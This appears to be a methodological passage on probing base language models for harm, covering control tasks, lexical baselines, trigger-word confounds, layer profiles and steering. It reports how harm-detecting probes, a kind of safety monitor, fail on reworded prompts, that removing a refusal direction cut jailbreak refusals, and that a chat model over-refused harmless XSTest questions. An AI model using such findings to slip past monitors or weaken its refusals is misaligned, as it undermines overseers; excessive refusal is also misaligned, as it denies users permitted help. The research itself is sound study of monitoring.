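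For a yes-or-no harm label with permuted controls, the proportional reduction in error from the control task to the harm task has the same weakness as selectivity. The control error is always about 50%, so the score depends only on accuracy on the harm task. With the keyword colours as the control, the score also reflects how the models differ on the control task. Model A's error is 8% on harm and 12% on colours, a reduction of 0.33, while model B's errors are 10% and 30%, a reduction of 0.67, so B scores higher despite being less accurate on harm.

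### Control accuracy depends on the model

Both of those comparisons favour model B, but mainly because its activations make keywords harder to read. Li, Cotterell and Sachan raise this issue in *Probing via Prompting*. They argue that if a control task measured only the probe's ability to memorise, the score should be about the same whichever network the probe reads. They gave every word a random tag and tested three methods on GPT-2. The third trains a prefix that makes the model itself produce the tag.

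| Method | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 48.8% | 35.8% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Trained prefix | 74.5% | 7.7% |

Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. The two kinds of baseline also lead to different conclusions about the prefix method. It has the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained network, but on an untrained network it barely beats guessing the most common real tag, which suggests that it learns little by itself.

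The effect was reversed in Hewitt and Liang's experiment, where a linear probe predicted random tags more accurately from the untrained layers (75.7%) than from ELMo's trained ones (71.2% and 65.2%). This is probably because their untrained network kept its trained word embeddings, while the reset GPT-2 had none.

The objection means that control accuracy can't be treated as a property of the probe alone. This matters less for Hewitt and Liang's own use of selectivity, because their comparison of ELMo's layers relies on control accuracy varying with the activations. It is a problem for base models, though, because a better-trained model may represent both keywords and harm more clearly, and subtracting control accuracy then lowers its selectivity score for representing keywords well. Papers should therefore report the real and control accuracies separately, as well as the difference.

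### Excess separability

Braun proposes combining a random-label control with a second baseline, a classifier that uses only surface features of the text. The aim is to detect benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions. A probe must separate questions that may have been in the training data from questions that were not. If the two sets differ in topic or style, the probe can succeed even if the activations contain no trace of memory.

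The surface classifier therefore gets every feature that might separate the sets without using the model: averaged word embeddings, short character sequences, simple counts such as text length, and statistics on how predictable the text is under an unrelated model. Excess separability is the probe's accuracy at a given layer minus this classifier's accuracy. Braun then repeats the procedure with random labels and subtracts that result too. Since the questions are unique, this second result should be close to zero, and it is mainly a check for leaks.

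Braun found that the size of the excess is unreliable. In simulations with no contamination, increasing the surface classifier's inputs from 96 to 1,200 dimensions lowered its accuracy from 65% to 57%, because it had more weights to estimate from the same data. The false-alarm rate, based on the layer with the largest excess, rose from 3% to 99%. Braun's final test compares layers with one another, so the surface score cancels out. This test detected no contamination in several base models, even in one whose training data included the test questions 50 times.

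To apply the idea to harm, a researcher would subtract the accuracy of the best text-only classifier from that of the harm probe. Tsatsos made a similar comparison on four base models, fitting several text classifiers separately and using the best one. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that classifier's on prompts where both classes contained alarming words. Using the best of several classifiers reduces the risk that a single oversized, poorly fitted one will exaggerate the probe's advantage.

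For harm, however, subtracting the surface score removes legitimate evidence along with the accidental cues, because harmful texts differ from harmless ones in what they say, and some of their words reveal this. Contamination tests avoid this problem because whether a model has seen a question isn't a property of its wording, so any surface difference between the sets is a nuisance.

Subtracting the surface classifier's score can't change the ranking of base models if that classifier uses only the text, because it subtracts the same number from each model's score. If two models score 95% and 93% and the text classifier scores 70%, the excesses are 25 and 23 points. The subtraction is more useful for judging the text set, because if a text classifier already scores 92%, the excess can be at most 8 points.

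## Separating harmful meaning from trigger words and phrasing

A text-only classifier shows how well the words alone could separate harmful texts from harmless ones, but not whether a probe relied on those words. To find out, a researcher has to vary the wording and the harm separately and see which one the probe responds to. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this with standard harm probes and found that they responded mostly to the wording.

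### High accuracy that doesn't transfer

The study by Wang and colleagues covers seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were support vector machines that read the last layer's activations at the last token. The harmful prompts came from seven collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and the harmless ones from two collections of everyday instructions, Alpaca and Dolly, and two of factual questions. Probes trained on 80% of one harmful and one harmless collection were consistently more than 98% accurate on the remaining 20%.

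They then trained probes on Alpaca and one harmful collection, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three collections not used in training: Dolly, HarmBench and AdvBench. Each of these three contains only one class, so accuracy is the share of prompts the probe labels harmless on Dolly, and the share it labels harmful on HarmBench and AdvBench. A probe that labelled everything harmless would score 100% on Dolly and 0% on the other two. The table gives the range over the seven models.

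| Harmful prompts in training | Dolly, labelled harmless | HarmBench, labelled harmful | AdvBench, labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

Part of this collapse could come from a shift in the scores that doesn't change their order. Tsatsos found such a shift in four base models. A cut-off that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in one benchmark caught only 19–34% of those in another, although the AUROC there was still 0.67 to 0.84.

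A shift probably can't explain all of it, though. Six of the seven probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench ones. The probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench. One possible reason is that the probes learned to associate questions with harm. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Dolly contains many, whereas Alpaca and HarmBench consist largely of commands.

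Wang and colleagues also tried naive Bayes, a classifier that estimates how often each word or short word sequence occurs in each class and treats these as independent clues. Its accuracy within the datasets was 0.84 to 1.00, mostly above 0.95. Accuracy on these datasets therefore can't show whether a probe detects harm or vocabulary. The probes weren't necessarily counting words too, because two classifiers can be equally accurate for different reasons.

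### Three tests with harmless prompts

The next three tests use only harmless prompts, so a good probe should flag none of them.

In the first, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless and kept the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Accuracy on these prompts was between 8% and 37%, which means the probes still flagged 63–92% of them as harmful. Wang and colleagues predict that a probe that detected harmful meaning would score lower on the altered prompts, which makes sense only if accuracy means the share flagged. But they later describe a rise in accuracy as the probes correctly classifying the prompts as benign, so the correct label must be harmless.

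Since most of the alarming words were gone, the probes must have been responding to something else, such as the phrasing of AdvBench prompts. Logistic regression and a small neural network did no better, with about 23–30% accuracy on the altered prompts.

For the second test, GPT-4o rephrased the altered prompts, keeping their new, harmless meaning. Accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the original phrasing caused the false alarms. This is plausible, but a probe would also do well here if it labeled anything unfamiliar as harmless, as the results on HarmBench and AdvBench suggest many of these probes do. Rephrasing the original *harmful* prompts in the same way would help decide between the explanations. If the probe stopped flagging those too, its success on the harmless ones would mean little.

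The third test uses alarming words in harmless questions. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such questions, written by hand to test whether chat models refuse too much. They cover ten types, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), safe targets (gutting a fish) and fictional settings (building a weapon in Minecraft). Wang and colleagues report that the probes wrongly labelled 40–80% of them harmful. They attribute the errors to trigger words, but every XSTest prompt is a question, so the errors could also come from grammatical form. Testing the probes on equally short harmless questions without alarming words would help distinguish the two explanations.

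| Test prompts | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content replaced | Share labelled harmless (correct) | 8–37% |
| The same prompts, rephrased | Share labelled harmless (correct) | 82.7–100% |
| XSTest questions with alarming words | Share labelled harmful (incorrect) | 40–80% |

### What a probe's failure says about the model

These results are strong evidence against the probes, but much weaker evidence about whether the models represent harm. In a training set made from AdvBench and Alpaca, harm and phrasing both predict the label, so a probe can fit the labels using either one. A probe that relies on phrasing will fail on the altered prompts even if the model also represents harm well.

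Wang and colleagues accept that the models understand harm. They asked three of the tuned models whether each of the original prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench was malicious, and the models were right on 96.5–100% of them. But these prompts differ in wording as well as in harm, so the models could have used the same cues as the probes. Asking them about the bread and the bomb would be more informative. A model might also not judge whether a prompt is harmful until it is asked, in which case the activations for the prompt alone needn't contain the answer.

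They also plotted the activations along the directions of greatest variation, and the altered prompts lay close to the harmful originals. This shows that phrasing accounts for more of the variation than harm does. The plot would leave out a harm direction with little variation along it, so one could still exist.

A probe may also flag harmless text because the model itself represents that text as harmful. Röttger and colleagues found that the Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion parameters, under its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless XSTest questions and partly refused another 21.6%. They attribute this to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. A probe that flags "kill a Python process" in such a model may be reading its activations accurately. A researcher can check by training a new probe on harmful and harmless texts that contain alarming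 words equally often. If the new probe still flags the Python question, the problem is more likely to be in the activations than in the original probe.

Safety training doesn't seem to cause the problem. Wang and colleagues repeated the BeaverTailsEval experiment on the base versions of three models. The probes were 99.2–99.6% accurate within the dataset and flagged 33.1–46.7% of AdvBench, compared with 34.2–43.4% in the tuned versions.

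### Why a probe uses cues it doesn't need

A probe trained to detect harm will often rely partly on phrasing, even when harm alone is enough to sort the training texts. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this under favourable conditions, where the concept and the unrelated features occupy separate dimensions and the concept's own dimensions separate the classes perfectly. A probe that maximises the gap between the classes still gives some weight to an unrelated feature if that feature predicts the label among the texts closest to the boundary of a probe that uses only the concept.

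An example with two dimensions shows how this happens:

| Text | Harm | Phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly harmful | 1 | 1 |
| Severely harmful | 3 | −1 |
| Nearly harmful | −1 | −1 |
| Clearly harmless | −3 | 1 |

A probe that uses harm alone puts its boundary at 0 and sorts all four texts correctly, with a gap of 2 between the classes. A probe that weights harm and phrasing equally also sorts them correctly, but its gap is 2√2, or about 2.8, the widest possible. Training for the widest gap therefore gives phrasing as much weight as harm, and that probe labels a new text with a harm value of 1 and a phrasing value of −2 as harmless.

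Phrasing doesn't predict the label across the four texts as a whole. It matches the label only in the mildly harmful and nearly harmful texts, but those two determine the gap. Wording therefore has to be balanced among the borderline cases as well as over the whole text set. The difference of means does better here because the two class averages differ only in harm, so phrasing doesn't affect a probe built from them.

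The proof concerns probes that maximise the gap, but Kumar and colleagues note that logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution if training continues indefinitely. A strong penalty moves the probe closer to the difference of means. That helps in this example, but not when the class averages differ in phrasing, as they do for AdvBench and Alpaca.

### How much base-model probes add to the words

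In *Refusal Localizes*, Lee and colleagues report base-model AUROCs of 0.907–0.944, at least 0.06 higher than their word-frequency classifier's, so the activations carry information that word counts miss. That information could be about harm, but it could also be about word order or grammatical form.

Tsatsos used a harder set, XSTest, which has 250 harmless questions and 200 harmful ones. Röttger and colleagues wrote the harmful questions by changing the harmless ones as little as possible, such as replacing "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". Tsatsos tested each probe on types of question that it hadn't seen in training. Tsatsos then trained the probes on all of XSTest and tested them on 1,319 OR-Bench requests that sound harmful but aren't and 655 toxic requests.

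| Base model | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Alarming but harmless OR-Bench requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | |

All four probes clearly beat the text-only classifier on XSTest, but on OR-Bench the Llama probe's lead is only 0.03, within the margin of error. When Tsatsos replaced the alarming but harmless requests with ordinary Alpaca instructions, the AUROC rose to at least 0.944. The probes and the toxic requests stayed the same, so the whole difference comes from the choice of harmless texts.

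The models' ranking by how well they separate harm also differs between XSTest and OR-Bench. Qwen2.5-32B leads on both, but the order of the other three is reversed. The differences among those three on XSTest are small enough to be noise, but on OR-Bench the gap between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B is well outside the margin of error. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

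### A procedure for controlling the wording

The following steps make it much harder for a probe to succeed on wording alone:

1. Write the texts in matched pairs, as in the 150 families described earlier, but let the two texts in a pair differ in as few words as possible. Ask people who haven't seen the labels to judge every text.
2. List the trigger words and phrasings to control before fitting any probe. Make each of them equally common in harmful and harmless texts, including among the borderline cases.
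3. Fit several text-only classifiers on the same training texts as the probe, and keep the best one as the lexical baseline.
4. Train on some sources and test on others, using only sources that contain both classes.
5. Report the probe and the lexical baseline side by side, on familiar and unfamiliar sources, and give separate results for each combination of wording and harm.

Matched pairs remove the cue the writer had in mind, but they can introduce others. If one text is about killing a person and the other is about killing a Python process, "kill" no longer predicts harm, but "person" and "Python" do. This may be why a text-only classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest. For contamination tests, Braun requires that someone who sees only the texts can't beat chance at telling the two sets apart. For harm, a realistic goal is for a classifier that uses only word counts to do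 little better than chance.

The lexical baseline should be as strong as the data allow. Tsatsos's best baseline used sequences of three to five characters, while those using single words and prompt length scored lower, at 0.679 and 0.508. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which probes models for the capabilities a request calls for, also includes a baseline that uses sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that summarise a whole sentence. On ordinary requests, its probes were 92–94% accurate, compared with 83–86% for the text-only baselines. On requests with misleading wording, the probes were 60–62% accurate and the baselines 36–39%. The probes' accuracy fell by about a third, but their lead over the baselines grew from roughly 8 points to more than 20, so reporting only one of these changes would have been misleading.

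Holding out whole sources matters even when the text set is large. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. On the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation but 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset from the raw activations with 89% accuracy. When a dataset is entirely malicious or entirely benign, a probe can get the label right just by recognising the source.

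Part of that drop may come from pooling. Eleven of the datasets contained only one class, so they have no individual AUROC, and Fomin pooled the scores from probes trained on different data. If those probes' scores aren't on the same scale, pooling lowers the AUROC even when each probe ranks its own texts well. But accuracy also fell by a weighted average of 12.5 points on datasets that contained both classes, so single-class datasets can't explain the whole drop. If every held-out source contains both classes, a researcher can compute an AUROC for each source without pooling.

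Tsatsos recommends that researchers test a text-only classifier in the same way as the probe and include at least one unfamiliar dataset in the comparison. The last step extends that rule. Selectivity and excess separability can go in the same table, but neither replaces the results by combination, which show the direction of a probe's errors.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two base models and chooses "steal" as one of several trigger words. Crossing the trigger word with harm gives four kinds of request:

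| | Contains "steal" | Doesn't contain "steal" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | How can I steal a bike from the station? | How can I take a stranger's bike without anyone noticing? |
| Harmless | How often do people steal bikes from the station? | Where can I lock my bike at the station? |

The training set is confounded in the usual way. Trigger words occur in 90% of its harmful requests and 10% of its harmless ones. The test set has 100 requests of each kind. These invented figures show how many of them each probe flags:

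| | Base model A | Base model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, trigger word | 98% | 99% |
| Harmful, no trigger word | 60% | 30% |
| Harmless, trigger word | 45% | 72% |
| Harmless, no trigger word | 3% | 1% |

If the test set had the same mixture as the training set, the probes' accuracy would be 93.5% for A and 92.0% for B, and the models would look almost equal. On the crossed set, where all four kinds count equally, accuracy is 77.5% for A and 64.0% for B.

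For A, the table shows that harm raises the share of requests flagged by 98 − 45 = 53 points among requests with a trigger word and by 60 − 3 = 57 points among requests without one, an average of 55. A trigger word raises the share by 38 points among harmful requests and 42 among harmless ones, an average of 40. For B, the effect of harm is 28 points and the effect of a trigger word is 70. The standard errors are three to four points, so the probe on A responds more to harm than to the trigger word, while the probe on B responds more to the trigger word.

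It would be a mistake to conclude that B represents harm poorly. The researcher now trains new probes on a crossed training set, in which trigger words are equally common in both classes, and tests them on the same 400 requests:

| | Base model A | Base model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, trigger word | 93% | 92% |
| Harmful, no trigger word | 87% | 86% |
| Harmless, trigger word | 13% | 14% |
| Harmless, no trigger word | 7% | 8% |
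| Accuracy | 90% | 89% |

Both models represent harm about equally well, but trigger words are more prominent in model B's activations, so a probe relies on them more when its training data don't separate them from harm. If the data for safety training are confounded in the same way, model B may be more likely to learn to refuse requests that merely contain alarming words. This is only a guess, and the researcher would have to train both models to test it.

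Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score that expresses the first probe's reliance on the cue as a single number. It uses only the groups in which the cue points the wrong way, here harmful requests without a trigger word and harmless requests with one:

ψ = |1 − (accuracy of the probe on these groups) / (accuracy of a clean probe on these groups)|

Kumar and colleagues obtain the clean probe by training on texts that all have the same value of the cue, such as requests without trigger words. In this example, the probes from the crossed training set can stand in for it. On the two groups, the first probes' accuracy was 57.5% for A and 29% for B, and the new probes' accuracy is 87% and 86%. The scores are therefore 0.34 and 0.66, where 0 would mean the probe did as well as a clean one. In experiments with artificial sentences, where they could add or remove the cue directly, the score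 correlated at 0.83 with the cue's measured effect on a classifier's predictions.

If model B's accuracy had stayed near 64% after crossed training, that would be some evidence that the model doesn't cleanly separate harmful meaning from trigger words and phrasing. The researcher would still have to check that the probe had enough training texts and that harm isn't easier to detect at another token or layer.

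## Reading and comparing layer profiles

A probe that fails at one layer may succeed at another, so researchers often fit one at every layer. A layer profile plots the resulting separation scores against the depth of the network. It can show roughly where a base model's activations start to separate harmful texts from harmless ones, and whether the separation grows or fades in later layers. But the profile's shape also depends on the texts, the statistic used to measure separation and the kind of probe.

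### From a curve to a few numbers

At every layer, the researcher reads the activations at the same token, fits a new direction on the training texts and scores the held-out texts. The split and the rule for choosing the penalty should stay the same across layers. Tsatsos notes that when a widely used software library lists the activations of Llama and Qwen models, the last entry, unlike the others, has already passed through the network's final normalisation. This alone may cause a jump or dip at the end of a profile.

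Four numbers can summarise a profile. The peak is its highest score. The onset is the depth at which the score first passes a threshold and stays above it. The area under the profile, with depth running from 0 to 1, is the average score over the whole network. The band mean is the average score over a range of depths the researcher fixes in advance. Cao and colleagues used a similar summary, the median score over layers between 50% and 95% of the network's depth.

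The summaries can disagree. Suppose two base models have these d-primes, measured at only five depths to keep the example short:

| Relative depth | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Onset (first measured depth with a d-prime above 2) | 25% | 50% |
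| Area under the profile | 3.25 | 2.69 |
| Mean over the band from 50% to 95% | 4.0 | 4.0 |

B has the higher peak, A has the larger area, and the band means are equal. The peak matters most for a monitor that reads a single layer. The band mean is probably the best default for ranking base models, because one noisy layer hardly changes it and the researcher makes no choices after seeing the scores. The area also includes the early layers, where the score may mostly reflect which words a text contains.

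Onset is the least robust of the four. Zhou and colleagues trained two classifiers to label prompts as harmless, malicious or jailbreaks, which are written to get around a model's safety training. After the first layer of a Mistral chat model, a linear support vector machine had an accuracy of 32%, while a small neural network reached 97% on the same activations. The linear classifier didn't pass 95% until the fourth layer. Activations are often small in early layers, so a fixed regularization penalty may have lowered the linear classifier's accuracy there, in which case its late onset is weak evidence about the model.

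### Networks with different numbers of layers

Layer 20 is near the end of a 24-layer network but only a quarter of the way through an 80-layer one. Researchers therefore usually plot profiles against relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. The layers that Tsatsos's harm probes typically used in four base models show the difference this makes:

| Base model | Typical layer, counting from 1 | Number of layers | Relative depth |
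|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 19 | 28 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 32 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41 | 48 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | 64 | 69% |

Layers 19 and 44 look far apart but lie at almost the same relative depth.

Comparing layers by relative depth assumes that a deeper network spreads the same computation evenly over its layers, which may be false. In Zhou and colleagues' three-way task, the linear classifier passed 95% at the fourth layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model and at the sixth layer of the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model therefore reached this level later by layer number but earlier by relative depth, at 7.5% compared with 12.5%. It is safer to report both layer number and relative depth.

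Deeper networks also have more layers to choose from. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, avoided this by probing 12 evenly spaced layers in each of 16 models, ten of them base models, though this meant they could locate a change only to within about 8% of the depth. Their probes predicted facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, from the token where the model would begin its answer. They then measured how much asking the question improved the prediction. The improvement grew with model size in the second half of the network but not in the first quarter. A single peak taken over all the layers would have hidden this difference.

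### Choosing a layer without inflating its score

Plotting every layer's test score is harmless, but reporting the highest one as the model's score introduces an upward bias. In the earlier example, 32 probes with a true accuracy of 90% produced a best score of about 96% on 100 texts. With 80 layers, the best score would be about 97%, again assuming independent errors. The bias is also larger when the profile has a long plateau, because many layers could score highest by chance, than when it has a sharp peak. Choosing the best layer on test data therefore favours models that are deep or have flat profiles.

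In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) demonstrated the underlying problem with random data in which the two classes didn't differ. When they chose the classifier settings with the lowest cross-validated error, that error was a biased estimate of the error on new data. The layer is also a setting, so choosing the layer with the lowest cross-validated error introduces the same bias.

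Estimates of the bias from choosing a layer by its test score vary. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) probed networks trained on recordings of brain activity. Choosing the layer by test score instead of validation score raised the result by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it also reversed the conclusion about whether an inner layer beat the output layer. Acharya and colleagues found a bias of only 0.001 to 0.019 in language models, with 800 examples per task. The bias would probably be larger than that with a harm set of 300 texts.

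Nested validation removes this bias by choosing the layer without the test texts. With the 150 families described earlier, divided into five groups, it works like this:

1. Set one group aside.
2. Fit probes at every layer on three of the other four groups and score them on the fourth. Rotate until each of the four has served for validation, then choose the layer with the highest average score.
3. Refit the probe at that layer on all four groups, and score the group set aside once.
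4. Repeat until every group has been set aside once, and average the five scores.

The average measures the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, so it isn't the score of any one layer. The chosen layer often changes from one round to the next. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) ran 50 rounds on the last eight layers of an instruction-tuned Qwen model. Layer 30 was chosen 16 times, layer 29 was chosen 13 times, and each of the other six was chosen at least twice. The layers' average AUROCs ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878, so these results don't support saying that the model represents code correctness "at layer 30".

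Tsatsos found the same scatter for harm in base models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 over eight rounds. Using one fixed layer instead changed the AUROC by at most 0.019 in any of the four models. If a fixed layer works nearly as well, it makes sense to choose one on a separate set of texts. The same layer may also work in the model's later versions, since *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that truthfulness probes worked best at the same layer in the base and chat versions of every family it tested.

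### The early rise in base models

Zhou and colleagues published the best-known harm profiles of base models in 2024. They took malicious prompts from AdvBench and two similar collections, and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write harmless prompts. They trained classifiers on the last token's activations at every layer of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy was close to chance at the embedding layer, approached 80% after the first layer and soon passed 95% in both base and chat models.

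Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining rather than during alignment. Their experiment shows that a classifier can separate these prompts even when the model has had no safety training, but not that the classifier relies on ethical concepts or that the model needed pretraining to make the prompts separable.

The low score at the embedding layer makes the early rise look more impressive than it is. The last token's vector there reflects only that token, which is the same for every prompt in the chat format. The classifier therefore has to give every prompt the same label, which is why the linear classifier's accuracy in the three-way task was exactly 31.3% at the embedding layer of all ten chat models. The first layer's attention module then adds information about the other words to the last token's vector, and this alone could explain the jump in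 accuracy.

A fairer baseline is the average embedding of all the tokens in the prompt, scored with the same kind of probe. If this baseline already reaches 95% accuracy, a layer that reaches 96% has added very little. This is quite likely here, since word counts alone were usually more than 95% accurate on similar datasets.

Zhou and colleagues found similar evidence when they tested for overfitting. They trained classifiers on the activations of seven chat models to tell harmless prompts written by GPT-4 from harmless prompts written by Claude. Accuracy averaged 94–97% across layers, although the topics were very similar. Claude's prompts were longer, at 14 tokens compared with 10, but Zhou and colleagues couldn't tell whether length was the reason. Either way, activations can reveal a prompt's source. GPT-4 and Claude wrote all the harmless prompts in the main experiment and none of the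 malicious ones, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the source.

Results on unfamiliar data also count against a strong reading of the early rise. Wang and colleagues repeated one of their experiments at three depths in three instruction-tuned models:

| Layer | Accuracy within the training datasets | Share of AdvBench flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94–98% | 23–33% |
| Middle | about 100% | 32–46% |
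| Last | about 100% | 34–43% |

The first layer does almost as well as the others on familiar data, but it flags the smallest share of AdvBench in every model. Later layers seem to add information that transfers a little better, and a profile of accuracy on familiar data would not show this difference.

To show that pretraining matters, a researcher has to plot the profile of an untrained copy of the model. Jeon and colleagues did this for every model they tested, and in one case the untrained copy reproduced an early peak in the trained model's profile. An untrained language model still carries information about earlier words to the last token, so its profile might also rise somewhat in the early layers.

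The finding that base and chat models are about equal is weaker than it looks too, because both were close to the maximum accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also mapped the activations with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a page. In most chat models, malicious and harmless prompts formed clearly separate groups after eight or nine layers, but in base models they didn't separate well. Such maps are only rough evidence, but they suggest that harm accounts for more of the variation between prompts after post-training, a difference that accuracy doesn't measure.

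Zhou and colleagues may still be right that base models represent harm. Tsatsos's probes are better evidence for this because they beat text-only classifiers on questions that share alarming words. Those probes mostly used layers in the second half of the network, well after the early rise.

### Trajectories that start near zero

Mohammad and Bayazıt found a very different shape in instruction-tuned models. At each layer they fitted a Fisher discriminant *v* and computed the cosine between *v* and the last token's activations *h*:

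*p* = (*h*·*v*) / (‖*h*‖ ‖*v*‖)

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *p* stayed near zero for harmful prompts until about layer 8 of 32. It then rose steadily to 0.4 or more in the late layers, while *p* for harmless prompts stayed near zero on average.

This doesn't contradict the early rise in accuracy, because the cosine compares the harm signal with the length of the whole vector, whereas accuracy depends on the spread along *v*. Suppose the activations have a length of about 50 at both an early and a late layer:

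| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the class means along *v* | 1 | 20 |
| Standard deviation within each class along *v* | 0.2 | 4 |
| D-prime | 5 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Difference in average cosine | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Although both profiles describe the same activations, accuracy stays flat across layers while the cosine rises twentyfold. Fisher's discriminant makes small cosines more likely because it gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary little.

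Some of Mohammad and Bayazıt's results suggest that the early layers do carry a signal. When they refitted the direction at layer 4 on different random 80% portions of the data, the cosine between the fits averaged at least 0.97. Pure noise would give about 0.8 because the portions overlap, so the direction reflects a real difference between the classes. It is less clear whether that difference is harm. A detector that used only the first third of the layers had an F1 of 80–83, against 86–89 for all layers, but random directions scored 77–80 and the first token alone scored 79–82. The classes therefore differ in ways that have little to do with a harm direction.

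The studies also used different data. Zhou and colleagues' classes came from different writers, a difference that early layers can detect. Mohammad and Bayazıt took both classes from one collection, WildGuardMix, so differences in source should contribute less to the separation. Their models had also been post-trained, so part of the late rise may reflect preparation to refuse. Consistent with this, removing the direction somewhere around layers 14 to 18 cut the Llama model's refusals of jailbreak prompts from 94.5% to 61%. Removing it at layer 30, where the projection was larger, cut them only to 88%, so the highest point of a profile isn't necessarily the best place to intervene.

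Mohammad and Bayazıt argue that the rise tracks harmful intent, which becomes clear gradually, especially in jailbreaks that disguise it. Their figures for onset, the first layer at which *p* passes a fixed threshold, fit this poorly. In the Llama model, the average onset was 7.4 for jailbreaks, 14.2 for direct harmful requests and 19.4 for social stereotypes. If disguise delayed recognition, jailbreaks should have a later onset than direct requests. A simpler explanation is that early layers detect the distinctive style of jailbreaks. Computing accuracy, d-prime and the cosine on the same texts in a base model and its tuned version would show how much of the late rise comes from the statistic and how much from post-training.

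### What each shape supports

| Shape | What it supports | What it leaves open | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early rise, then a plateau | A probe can separate these texts after a few layers | Whether it uses harm or wording, and whether pretraining was necessary | Averaged embeddings, an untrained copy, texts from unfamiliar sources |
| Middle peak | The chosen score is highest at middle depth | Whether later layers lose the information or only add noise | D-prime along a Fisher discriminant, with the total variance plotted beside it |
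| Late rise | The chosen score grows with depth | Whether early layers lack the distinction, and whether the growth reflects harm or the coming output | Accuracy at early layers, the same profile in the base model |

The shape of a layer profile can change with the label, even when the model stays the same. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) gives profiles for fine-tuned models. Probes for harmful behaviour had their highest AUROC around layers 32 to 48 and declined slightly towards the end, while probes for the models' self-assessments stayed above 0.9 from layer 8 onwards. A middle peak for harm therefore doesn't imply one for other information, which can be just as readable much earlier.

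The token at which activations are read matters in the same way. Cao and colleagues found that the loss of separation at the last token of the chat template began between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, while separation at the last token of the request persisted at every depth.

A late rise is especially hard to interpret in a base model, because the last layers prepare the model's prediction of the next word. If harmful passages tend to continue in a darker tone, the late layers may separate them by the words likely to follow. Acharya and colleagues found a similar ambiguity with spelling. In larger models, they could read more about a word's letters from the token where the answer begins than from the word's own tokens. They leave open whether the late layers had computed something new, combined information from several tokens, or put existing information into a form that a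 linear probe can read.

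## Measuring the effect of steering in a base model

Steering tests whether a direction that a probe can detect also influences the text the model generates. The score depends on the steering method, its strength and the outcome measured.

### Adding a direction

The simplest method takes the difference of means *v* (harmful minus harmless) at some layer and replaces the residual stream *h* there with

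*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

A positive α pushes the model towards harmful text, and a negative α pushes it away. Later layers compute from *h*′. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) adds the vector only at the last token, whereas *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds its vector at every token. The same α is a larger intervention when the vector is added at every token, so a paper has to state which positions it uses.

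Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, change selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module. They fitted a separate probe to each head of the base model LLaMA-7B, using true and false answers to questions. Many heads were close to chance, but the best had a validation accuracy of 83.3%. The method keeps the *K* most accurate heads and shifts the output *z* of each one:

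*z*′ = *z* + ασθ

Here θ is a direction of length 1 and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. The direction can come from the probe's weights or from the difference of means.

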